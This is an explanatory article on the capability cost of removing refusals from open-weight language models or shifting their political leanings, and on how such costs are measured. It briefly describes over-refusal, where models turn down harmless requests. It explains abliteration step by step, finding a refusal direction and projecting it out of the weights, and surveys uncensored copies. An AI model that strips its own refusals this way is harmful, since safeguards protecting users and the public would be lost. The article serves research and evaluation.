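# What It Costs in Capability to Change a Language Model's Refusals or Political Leanings

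## Refusals, political leanings and the idea of an alignment tax

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a passage. A chat assistant writes its replies by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Assistants decline some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. They also have political leanings. When researchers ask about welfare, migration or the environment, the large commercial assistants fairly consistently give left-leaning answers, while the answers of smaller open models are more mixed. Developers train models to refuse on purpose, but political leanings can arise without anyone choosing them. Both depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with a copy of the weights can try to change either one. The alignment tax is the loss of ability that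 results from such a change.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text, mostly from the web, through the network and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but continues text where a user would want an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows their effect with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

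Those later stages make up post-training. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers, and continues with preference training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for both with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their 40 contractors wrote answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts and ranked competing outputs for a dataset of 33,000. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Many developers now skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization.

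The newest stage uses verifiable rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a reward as the output of a simple deterministic function instead of a large model. For example, the function might check whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the key. Developers use this stage mainly for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

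### Where the refusals and the leanings come from

Models learn to refuse requests mainly in post-training. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant should politely refuse when asked to help with a dangerous act. Developers implement such a rule by including refusals among the example answers and instructing raters to prefer refusals when a request is harmful. The model therefore takes on the standards of the people who wrote and ranked the answers. Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, and they made no claim about human values in general. Training can also go too far and cause over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

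Models get some of what they need to refuse harmful requests from pretraining. Askell and colleagues placed fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before the user's question and did no fine-tuning on refusals. The assistant refused nothing in those conversations, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. Ordinary text evidently contains enough about how such an assistant behaves for a model to infer behavior that the examples don't show.

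Political leanings start earlier, in pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models with non-overlapping sources (Pythia, Falcon 2 and Olmo 3) and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining data. Political documents make up about 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining data, but they lean left more heavily, by roughly 6.3 to one in Olmo 3's example answers and 4.5 to one in its preference data.

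The same team then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, using different wordings and repeated draws. The models' positions on eight policy issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in the documents. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the finished versions, differing only in how strongly. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across eight issues cannot establish that the text caused the leaning. They could follow only Olmo 3 through every stage.

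*Value Drifts* (2025) attributes more to post-training. Its experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models suggest that the example answers generally establish a model's values and later preference training rarely realigns them. The two findings are compatible if pretraining sets the direction of a leaning and the example answers determine how firmly the model expresses it, though neither study tests this directly. If this explanation is right, a political leaning originates earlier in training than a refusal and might be harder to change without side effects.

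### The alignment tax

The phrase "alignment tax" is older than chat assistants. The earliest use cited in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry defines the term broadly, as everything developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, including extra time and computing power.

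Askell and colleagues turned the idea of an alignment tax into a measurement for language models, and later work usually traces the term to them. They ran the same tests with and without their fourteen-conversation prompt and compared the scores. Their heading, "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", fits the results on Python programming tests, where the prompt lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the largest.

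Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates the loss of performance from the cost of development and from the delay before release. There is a performance tax on some capability if the model scored Z on it before alignment and scores less than Z afterwards. On any one benchmark, then:

tax = original model's score − edited model's score

The unit of the tax is the percentage point (pp). A fall in score from 70% to 63% is a tax of 7 pp, and a rise is a negative tax. Many papers instead report the edited model's score minus the original's, so the same loss appears as −7. Leike also proposes converting the tax into money by counting the extra computing the aligned model needs to recover its old performance. If it must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

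Christiano and Askell were thinking of what is lost in making a model safer. Subtracting the edited copy's capability from the original model's works just as well when the edit removes refusals or moves the model to the right politically, although "alignment" is then an odd word for it.

Six benchmarks supply most of the scores:

- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and mainly tests knowledge.
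- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set.
- HellaSwag tests common sense by asking which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene.
- GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine; researchers mostly use its 198-question "Diamond" subset.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest of 15 problems for strong secondary-school students, so a single problem is worth almost 7 pp.
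- TruthfulQA poses questions to which popular misconceptions suggest a false answer.

### Who changes a model, and why

Hobbyists and independent researchers do most of the direct editing of weights to suppress refusals. Some want a model for fiction or security work that never refuses, while others want to know how robust the original refusals were. They need an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction along which the two differ on average, and remove it. This is the original form of abliteration, and it requires no retraining.

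Further training can also reduce refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two approaches to removing censorship from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model that evades questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan. In one, researchers fine-tuned the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions. In the other, they identified and removed the weights most associated with the censorship. Both approaches reportedly reduced or eliminated refusals and left the model's ability largely intact. DeepSeek's own app also uses filters on the company's servers to interrupt or overwrite replies. Removing them doesn't affect the model's ability because its weights don't change.

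Shifting a model's politics has so far been mostly a research exercise. Researchers train partisan fine-tunes, which are models trained to express left-leaning or right-leaning views, to find out how easily a model can be steered. Earlier studies reviewed by Ceron and colleagues made models slightly less left-leaning, and one found that steering a model's politics in one language carries over into others. A company might do the same to bring its product closer to the political centre or to its customers' views. Ceron and colleagues also warn of propaganda at scale.

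Refusals are normally added by the developer before release, or by a firm that adapts an open model for the public. Reasoning models have made this work urgent again. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from the s1.1-7B model, which gave safe responses to only 38% of harmful prompts on average.

### Two expectations about the cost

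One view is that values form a thin layer over a model's abilities. Its best-known version is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of the 2023 paper *LIMA*, which says that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style of answer to use. Lambert quotes the hypothesis to dispute it. If the hypothesis is right, a modest set of examples should be enough to change a model's behavior. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that ten training samples were enough to bring out effective refusals, and they suggest that safety training mostly activates something the model already has.

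The rival view is that changing a model's values should also disturb its knowledge and skills. Lin points out that fine-tuning and preference training update the same weights that hold all of these. Lambert adds that post-training also builds ability. The Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training alone. Developers have since spent a larger share of their computing on this stage, so an edit that undoes part of it could do more damage. Xie and colleagues, who needed only ten samples for refusals, also found that training their model on a dataset of bare refusals cut its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 57.8% to 18.5%. The model regained most of the lost accuracy once they had it rephrase the training examples in its own words.

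Neither argument settles the question without measurements. Values and skills share weights, but a model has billions of them, so there may be ways to change a refusal without affecting arithmetic. Lin interprets DeepSeek-R1's censorship as a substantial part of the model that can still be partly edited. The ten samples show that refusals are easy to change, but not what else changes with them.

The two views predict different scores. If values are a thin layer, an edited model should match the original on MMLU or GSM8K within measurement error, however much its behaviour has changed. Any losses should come from clumsy technique, and a more careful edit should remove them. If values and ability depend on the same internal mechanisms, losses should appear on tests unrelated to harm or politics and grow with the size of the behaviour change. Some loss should also remain even with the most careful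 method available. Long chains of reasoning are probably the most vulnerable, since one mistake can spoil the answer, so scores would fall on GPQA and AIME before HellaSwag.

TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence for either side, because developers train for truthfulness just as they train for refusals. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the GPT-3 model it came from. An edit that undoes part of post-training could therefore lower the score without changing what the model knows.

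### Who sets the defaults

A model's defaults are its behaviour when the user gives no special instructions. Once a model's weights are published, others can try to change its defaults. If they can do so with little or no loss of capability, refusals in an open model would restrain only the users who don't bother to remove them, and a party or a government could issue a version of a leading open model that reflects its own politics. That would matter for elections as well as for safety. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that around 13% of eligible UK voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice.

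If changing a model's defaults makes it less capable, outsiders must choose between the developer's values and a weaker model, and most will probably keep the developer's values. Leike thinks that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can switch easily. He was writing about companies that make their models safer, and a high tax would give them a reason to train their models to refuse less. Anyone offering an altered copy would face the same pressure.

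All of this concerns models with public weights. When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can at most fine-tune the model through a service the developer provides. Lin notes that they also cannot see whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter in front of them.

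## How the loss is measured and how measurements mislead

An alignment tax is the difference between a model's benchmark scores before and after an edit, so anything else that changes between the two runs can look like a tax or hide one. Many reported losses are only a point or two, and chance or test settings can each move a score by more than that.

### The before-and-after test

The tester runs the original model and the edited copy through the same benchmark and tries to change nothing except the weights. Both models get the same questions in the same prompt format, including the wording, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and any worked examples before the question. Both use the same decoding settings, which are the rule for choosing each token (a word or word fragment) from the model's probabilities and the maximum answer length in tokens. The same program extracts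 and marks the answers, and both models store their weights at the same numerical precision.

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) used a protocol of this kind to test models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Every benchmark run used the same version of lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, and model weights rounded to 8 bits. The prompts included five worked examples before each MMLU or GSM8K question and ten before each HellaSwag question.

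Scores can mislead even when every model is tested with the same settings, because the settings themselves may be bad. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a hobbyist analysis from August 2026, compares a Google reasoning model with twelve edited copies. In an early GSM8K run, 92% of the responses were empty. The worked examples had sent the model into loops of reformatting, and a rule that stopped generation at the word "Question:" had cut its reasoning short. With both removed, the original model scored 82.0%.

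Testers often round a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, a step called quantization, so that the model fits on a cheaper graphics card. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that one 4-bit method turned 8 to 16% of MMLU answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, even though quantization generally left total accuracy within a point or two. Rounding the original and edited models the same way is fair on average, but it may change different answers in each, which adds noise to the difference between their scores.

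Rounding can erase most of an edit before it is tested. Two of the Gemma copies were adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. When the adapters were merged into the model and saved at 16 bits, most of their changes were too small for the format to represent, so those weights rounded back to their original values. Abliterlitics therefore ran the adapters separately at 32 bits. A test of the merged files would have found almost no capability loss because almost none of the edit was left.

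### Sampling error

A benchmark contains some of the questions its makers could have asked. With a different set of equally good questions, the same model would get a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, which gives the usual standard error for a proportion. For a score s on n questions:

standard error = √( s × (1 − s) / n )

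At 70% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,319), or about 1.3 percentage points. The standard errors in Young's GSM8K runs were between 1.23 and 1.38 percentage points.

The difference between two independent scores has a larger standard error, the square root of the sum of the two squares, which is about 1.8 pp here. By the usual 95% convention a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors before it counts as distinguishable from zero. Two independent GSM8K scores near 70% must therefore differ by about 3.5 pp. The requirement depends heavily on the size of the benchmark:

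| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one score at 70% | Gap required between two independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.4 pp | 1.1 pp |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.3 pp | 3.5 pp |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.3 pp | 9 pp |
| AIME | 15 | 11.8 pp | 33 pp |

The tests of long reasoning, where damage seems most likely to appear first, are also the ones least able to detect it.

A before-and-after test can do much better than this, because both models answer the same questions. The tester can compare the answers question by question and ignore those on which the two models agree. Suppose that after an edit 40 GSM8K answers turn from right to wrong and 27 turn from wrong to right. Then:

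net loss = (40 − 27) / 1,319 = 1.0 pp

standard error = √( 40 + 27 − 13² / 1,319 ) / 1,319 = 0.6 pp

The 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.2 percentage points to a loss of 2.2. The edit may have caused no loss, but a loss of 3 points is very unlikely. Comparing two independent scores could not have shown this.

McNemar's test makes the same comparison by treating each of the 67 changed answers as a coin toss. If the edit were neutral, each answer would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 27 would come up about 14% of the time. The test leaves out questions on which both models agree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a smaller example with 20 problems, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. Only those nine count, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

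How much pairing helps depends on how many answers change. In the example, about 5% do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across a very large number of model pairs that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score, which would be 1.3 pp here. An edited copy should be more similar to its original than two arbitrary models are to each other, but it may not be. Dutta and colleagues saw 12 to 30% of GSM8K answers change between right and wrong under quantization. At 30%, the paired standard error is 1.5 pp, and pairing loses most of its advantage. If a paper reports only the two scores, readers can't tell which case applies. They also need the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and the number that changed from wrong to right.

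Scores also vary because the model samples its answers, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. Miller calculates that if the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so it persists however many times the model takes the 15-problem AIME.

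On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable gap between two models at 11 percentage points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Some testers set the temperature to zero instead, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Miller advises against this unless the model will run that way in use. It may turn a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time into one it always gets wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance due to the choice of questions. Reusing a random seed doesn't help either, because a fixed seed reproduces the draws only on the exact same model, as Wang notes.

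### Answers that never arrive

A model can lose points on GSM8K by getting the arithmetic wrong or by failing to produce an answer. It may run out of tokens or go round in circles, and a deployed assistant may refuse the question. Benchmarks normally mark a missing answer as wrong. If u is the share of questions left unanswered and a is the accuracy on the rest, then:

score = (1 − u) × a

A model that leaves 5% of the questions unanswered and gets 80% of the rest right scores 76%. If the original model answered every question with the same accuracy, the benchmark shows a loss of 4 percentage points even though the model's arithmetic ability hasn't changed.

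A tester who publishes as DreamFast ran into a large error of this kind with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Featherless AI's *Qwen3.5 27B Uncensored HauhauCS Aggressive Safetensor Benchmark* (2026) dates the model card to 16 April 2026, and the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces the results. DreamFast first used the harness's default limit of 256 tokens per answer. The original model tended to discuss the task at length before solving it, so the limit cut off 53% of its answers and it scored 34.5%. One edited copy wrote more briefly and scored 60.3%. DreamFast recorded the gap of 26 percentage points as "+26%". With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the original scored 83.9% and the edited copy 91.5%.

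Most of the apparent gain therefore came from answer length. The remaining gap of nearly 8 pp is too large to be sampling error, but it may not reflect better arithmetic, because its size depends on how the program finds the final answer in the text. A looser extraction rule widened the gap to 11.4 pp and changed a second edited copy's result from a 0.4 pp gain to a 1.1 pp loss.

Truncation can also hide damage. In results for a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, also carried by FriendliAI, the 2,048-token limit still cut off about 14% of the original's answers. The original scored 74.3%. The first edited copy scored 71.7% with 17% of answers cut off, and the second scored 68.8% with only 2.2% cut off. Dividing each score by the share of answers that finished (1 − u) gives an accuracy of about 86% for the original, 86% for the first copy and 70% for the second. The first copy's loss of under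 3 pp disappears, while the second's grows from 5.5 pp to 16 pp. According to the model card, the second copy finished more often because its damaged reasoning produced shorter answers.

These corrected figures are rough, because the questions a model finishes answering aren't a random sample. When the 256-token limit cut off 53% of the original Qwen3.5-27B's answers, its accuracy on the rest was 34.5 / 0.47, or about 73%. With a higher limit, it scored 83.9% on the full set. Raising the limit and rerunning the test is better than dividing by the share of finished answers.

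A higher limit doesn't help when the model is stuck in a loop. Reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves until the budget runs out, and some edits make this much more frequent. Abliterlitics separates the two kinds of failure by reporting a headline score, in which empty responses count as wrong, and an answered-only score. Two of the edited copies show the difference:

| Gemma 4 12B on GSM8K | Unanswered (u) | Accuracy on the rest (a) | Headline score |
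|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| One edited copy | 24.0% | 88.0% | 66.9% |
| Another edited copy | 38.2% | 86.0% | 53.1% |

The first copy's headline loss is 15.1 pp, about 14.5 pp of which comes from extra unanswered questions. Abliterlitics concludes that the copy's mathematics is intact and calls the answered-only score the true measure of capability. That is too generous, because loops may occur mainly on the harder problems, which would leave an easier test for the answered-only score. A model that gives no answer to a quarter of simple word problems is also less useful, whatever the reason. The headline score measures what a user gets, though the answered-only score helps to locate the fault. A paired test on the questions that both models finished would measure arithmetic more fairly than either score. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice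 testing, is stricter and counts unscored questions as wrong in its paired comparisons.

### What short multiple-choice tests miss

MMLU and HellaSwag largely avoid missing answers because the model usually doesn't have to write anything. The harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as the answer. This is fast and removes the noise of sampling answers, and Miller recommends using such probabilities where the task allows it. However, this method can't detect whether a model becomes incoherent partway through writing an answer.

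It also stops a reasoning model from reasoning before it answers, which removes much of its ability. Gemma 4 12B scored roughly 25 pp lower on these tests than in Google's published results, because Google let the model reason first. Comparisons between copies remain valid, but they measure only the model's immediate guesses. An unchanged HellaSwag score is also weak evidence that an edit was harmless. The edited copy that left 24% of GSM8K unanswered gained 1.2 pp on HellaSwag, and the copy that left 38% unanswered lost only 0.5 pp there but 22.4 pp on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

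A multiple-choice test can conceal change even on the questions it includes. Dutta and colleagues use the word "flips" for answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In most of the compressed models they tested, accuracy moved by 2 pp or less while 5% or more of the answers flipped. The gains and losses largely cancel because wrong answers change more often than right ones, which makes up for the fact that only one of the three other options on a four-option question is correct. Wrong answers tend to have a narrow lead over the model's second choice, so a small disturbance is more likely to overturn them. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the originally wrong MMLU answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

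Dutta and colleagues found that models with many of these flips gave clearly worse written replies than their originals on MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn conversations, even where multiple-choice accuracy had held. They studied compression, and an edit to refusals may behave differently, but their result is a reason to test written answers as well. *A, B, C, or Stable?* finds that accuracy and sensitivity to the order of the options can also diverge, so two models with equal scores may differ in how much their choices depend on that order.

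### KL divergence

Because accuracy can stay still while a model changes, testers also measure the change in its probabilities directly. The standard measure is KL divergence. For one position in a text, let p(v) be the probability that the original model gives to token v, and q(v) the probability that the edited copy gives to it. Then:

KL = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the original model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the copy gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037 with natural logarithms. If it gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37.

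Tests of abliterated models usually apply the formula to the first token of the reply and average the result over a set of prompts. Young used 100 harmless prompts to detect changes where there should be none, and regards a value below 0.1 as excellent and one above 1.0 as indicating a significant shift. This method needs only one step of computation per prompt, and a refusal often shows in the opening words. However, measuring only the first token can't detect anything that goes wrong later in the reply.

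For a response of T tokens, the formula averages over every position t:

KL = (1 / T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

Both models have to process the same text for this measurement. If each continued its own text, they would soon be predicting different sentences and the comparison would mean little. In most of the tests in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) had the original model write the response, then recorded what the original and the altered copy would each predict next at every position.

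KL figures from different reports are hard to compare because some cover only the first token and others the whole response, and because they depend heavily on the text used. Almeida Felicio examined 802 altered copies of 19 models and found that the share of positions at which the most probable token changes grows roughly with the square root of KL. The multiplier ranges from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text, so the same whole-response KL of 0.01 can mean that the most probable token changes at 1.3% of positions or at 5.7%. On GSM8K, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so a given KL corresponds to fewer changed positions than in ordinary prose.

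Averages across prompts can also mislead. The Gemma copy that left 24% of GSM8K questions unanswered had a mean first-token KL of 0.84 but a median of 0.08, so its opening words hardly changed on most prompts and changed drastically on a few. KL divergence measures how much a model's outputs have changed, and experiments are needed to show whether it also predicts lost capability.

### Controls

A careful before-and-after test can show that an edited copy of a model scores lower, but researchers need controls to tell whether changing the model's values caused the loss, because almost any change to the weights might have done the same.

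The simplest control is to run the unedited model twice. Two runs of one adapted Gemma copy, with the same settings and zero temperature, led to different verdicts on 14 of 400 harmful prompts (3.5%). *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work in which Blagojevich and Sunderland count an effect of quantization only if it is larger than the changes caused by switching software, restarting, or processing a different number of questions at once.

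Testers also need to run the original model under every setting they use for the edited copy. When Abliterlitics switched on Gemma's thinking mode for the harmful prompts, the original model's keyword-based compliance rate rose from 18.8% to 33.5%. Without that run, the tester could have attributed the whole increase to the edit.

Testing many copies on many benchmarks also produces false positives. Twelve edited copies with nine scores each give 108 differences, and at the 95% level about five would look significant even if no edit had any effect. *A, B, C, or Stable?* raises its threshold for significance to allow for 36 comparisons per benchmark. Some abliteration tools search at random and produce a different copy each time, so repeating the edit helps check whether a result from one copy holds for the method.

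For direct edits to the weights, the most informative control is a random edit, which changes the same layers by the same amount but in a direction unrelated to refusal. If both edits lower the GSM8K score by 1 pp, the loss comes from disturbing the weights and is not specific to refusals. If only the refusal edit lowers the score, refusal and arithmetic probably depend on some of the same mechanisms. Almeida Felicio used random noise in the weights as a baseline for compression methods. For a given KL divergence, most of the methods disturbed the model's choice between its two leading tokens about as much as the noise did, with ratios between 0.915 and 1.005.

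Measuring the loss from fine-tuning requires a comparison with a second model trained on neutral data, with the same number of examples, similar answer lengths and the same training settings. Suppose the original model scores 70%, a copy trained on neutral essays scores 68%, and a copy trained on partisan essays scores 67%. The total loss is 3 percentage points, but only 1 point comes from the political content. The form of the neutral text matters as much as its subject. Xie and colleagues found that training on bare refusals did far more damage than training on refusals in the model's own words. Comparing only with the original model would therefore have made refusal itself seem responsible for a loss that came largely from how the examples were written.

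## Removing refusals by editing the weights

Abliteration is based on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each an internal direction that largely controls whether the model refuses. They estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing, so the edit's effect on the model's other abilities matters more than its price.

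### The refusal direction

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token it processes. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the list typically has about 4,000 entries. Each layer of the network computes an update from the activation and adds it, and the final version determines the probabilities of the next token. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Moving the point in a particular direction often corresponds to a change in meaning, such as from a negative tone to a positive one.

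Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and on harmless instructions and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

They then scaled the difference to a length of 1. Call the result r. For any activation x, multiplying the matching entries of r and x and adding up the products gives r·x, which measures how far x extends along r. The edit subtracts exactly that much:

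x′ = x − r(r·x)

After the subtraction, r·x′ is zero, whatever the user asked. An editor can subtract every time the model runs, or apply the same projection once to the weights that write into the activations. Arditi and colleagues show that the two methods are mathematically equivalent. Editing the weights produces an ordinary copy of the model that others can download and run.

Without r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding r to the activations made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. So r very probably has a causal influence on refusal. It is less clear what r represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. If so, removing r could also weaken other abilities, since a model presumably uses its representation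 of harm for more than refusing requests.

### How a projection can damage other abilities

Suppose an activation had only two entries, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1). Then:

r·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

x′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

Suppose the model also uses the first entry for arithmetic. The edit unintentionally damages arithmetic by cutting that entry from 3 to 1.44, because r points partly along it. If r were (0, 1), the result would be (3, 0), and arithmetic would be unaffected.

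More generally, if an ability depends on a direction a, also of length 1, the edit reduces its signal by (a·r)(r·x), which is the overlap between the two directions multiplied by the amount of r in the activation. Here the reduction is 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.56. If either factor is close to zero, the edit has little effect on the ability.

Real models have thousands of dimensions rather than two. Two directions chosen at random among 4,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, compared with 0.6 in the example. If refusal and arithmetic were unrelated, removing r should therefore hardly affect arithmetic. A large overlap would suggest that the model uses some of the same computations for both.

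A crude edit can also cause damage even where the model keeps the two separate. The difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions captures everything that distinguishes the two sets, including topic and wording. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) cites an experiment by Petrov in which comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones on the same topics yielded no usable refusal direction. The edit may therefore remove some information about a request's topic.

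The projection can also change more than refusals. If r·x is usually 1 on ordinary harmless text, setting it to zero gives later layers inputs that were rare in training. Refined variants of the edit try to limit such side effects.

### Small changes on standard tests

Arditi and colleagues compared the original and edited models on MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science. These are the scores, in percent, for the largest model of each family:

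| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
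| Average change | −0.4 pp | 0.0 pp | +0.3 pp | −2.1 pp |

Outside TruthfulQA, most of these changes look like noise. Of all the models tested, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score outside the 99% confidence interval of the original model's score. Those intervals are wide, extending about 3.5 pp either way for a mid-range score on GSM8K, so the result rules out large losses but not small ones. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, before long chains of reasoning were common, and the test program gave them the questions without the chat format normally used for users' messages.

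The TruthfulQA scores fell for all five models in the table, which would happen about once in 32 tries if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. Arditi and colleagues point out that the questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. They also cite earlier work in which researchers removed refusals by fine-tuning and saw the same drop. If two different methods lower the score, the cause is probably the change in behaviour they share rather than the projection. A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may also correct false premises less often, without having lost any knowledge.

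In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and, as a control, removed random directions from other copies of the same models. In every model, both edits left MMLU accuracy within about 2 percentage points of the original. This fits the estimate that a single direction overlaps little with any unrelated ability, and it gives no sign that the knowledge MMLU tests depends on the refusal direction.

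The same experiments show that a model's behavior can change a lot while its MMLU score stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the opening of a harmful answer for each model, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The unedited Qwen3-14B said it had intended its own replies 74 percentage points more often than the forced ones. Removing the refusal direction reduced this gap to close to zero, but removing a random direction had about as much effect. On the much larger Gemma 3 27B, removing random directions left the gap near its original level, while removing the refusal direction nearly closed it.

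For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers found no direction that met their limit on KL divergence, even after they relaxed the limit. They concluded that their edit removed a substantial amount of harmless behaviour along with the refusals. Yet this model's MMLU score also stayed within about 2 percentage points of its original score. An unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that an edit removed only refusals.

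### Larger losses in written answers

The first large loss appeared in Young's 2025 comparison of abliteration methods, in which three models had a full set of scores from before the edit. Young edited each with three methods. One searches automatically through many versions of the edit, and the other two apply it in a single pass. The GSM8K results were:

| Model | Original score | Search method | Single pass, method A | Single pass, method B |
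|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | −4.47 pp | −0.99 pp | −0.23 pp |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | −0.15 pp | −0.91 pp | −0.23 pp |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | −18.81 pp | +1.51 pp | −0.38 pp |

Seven of the nine changes are within sampling error. DeepSeek's loss of 4.47 pp is just over the roughly 3.8 pp needed to distinguish two independent scores from sampling error. Yi's loss of 18.81 pp is about ten standard errors, so the choice of questions cannot explain it. The search method's average loss of 7.8 pp is not typical of any of the three models, because one lost almost nothing and another lost more than twice the average.

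The edit that lowered Yi's GSM8K score by 18.81 percentage points lowered its MMLU score by only 1.56 points and its HellaSwag score by 1.54. Someone who ran only the multiple-choice benchmarks would have concluded that the edit did little damage.

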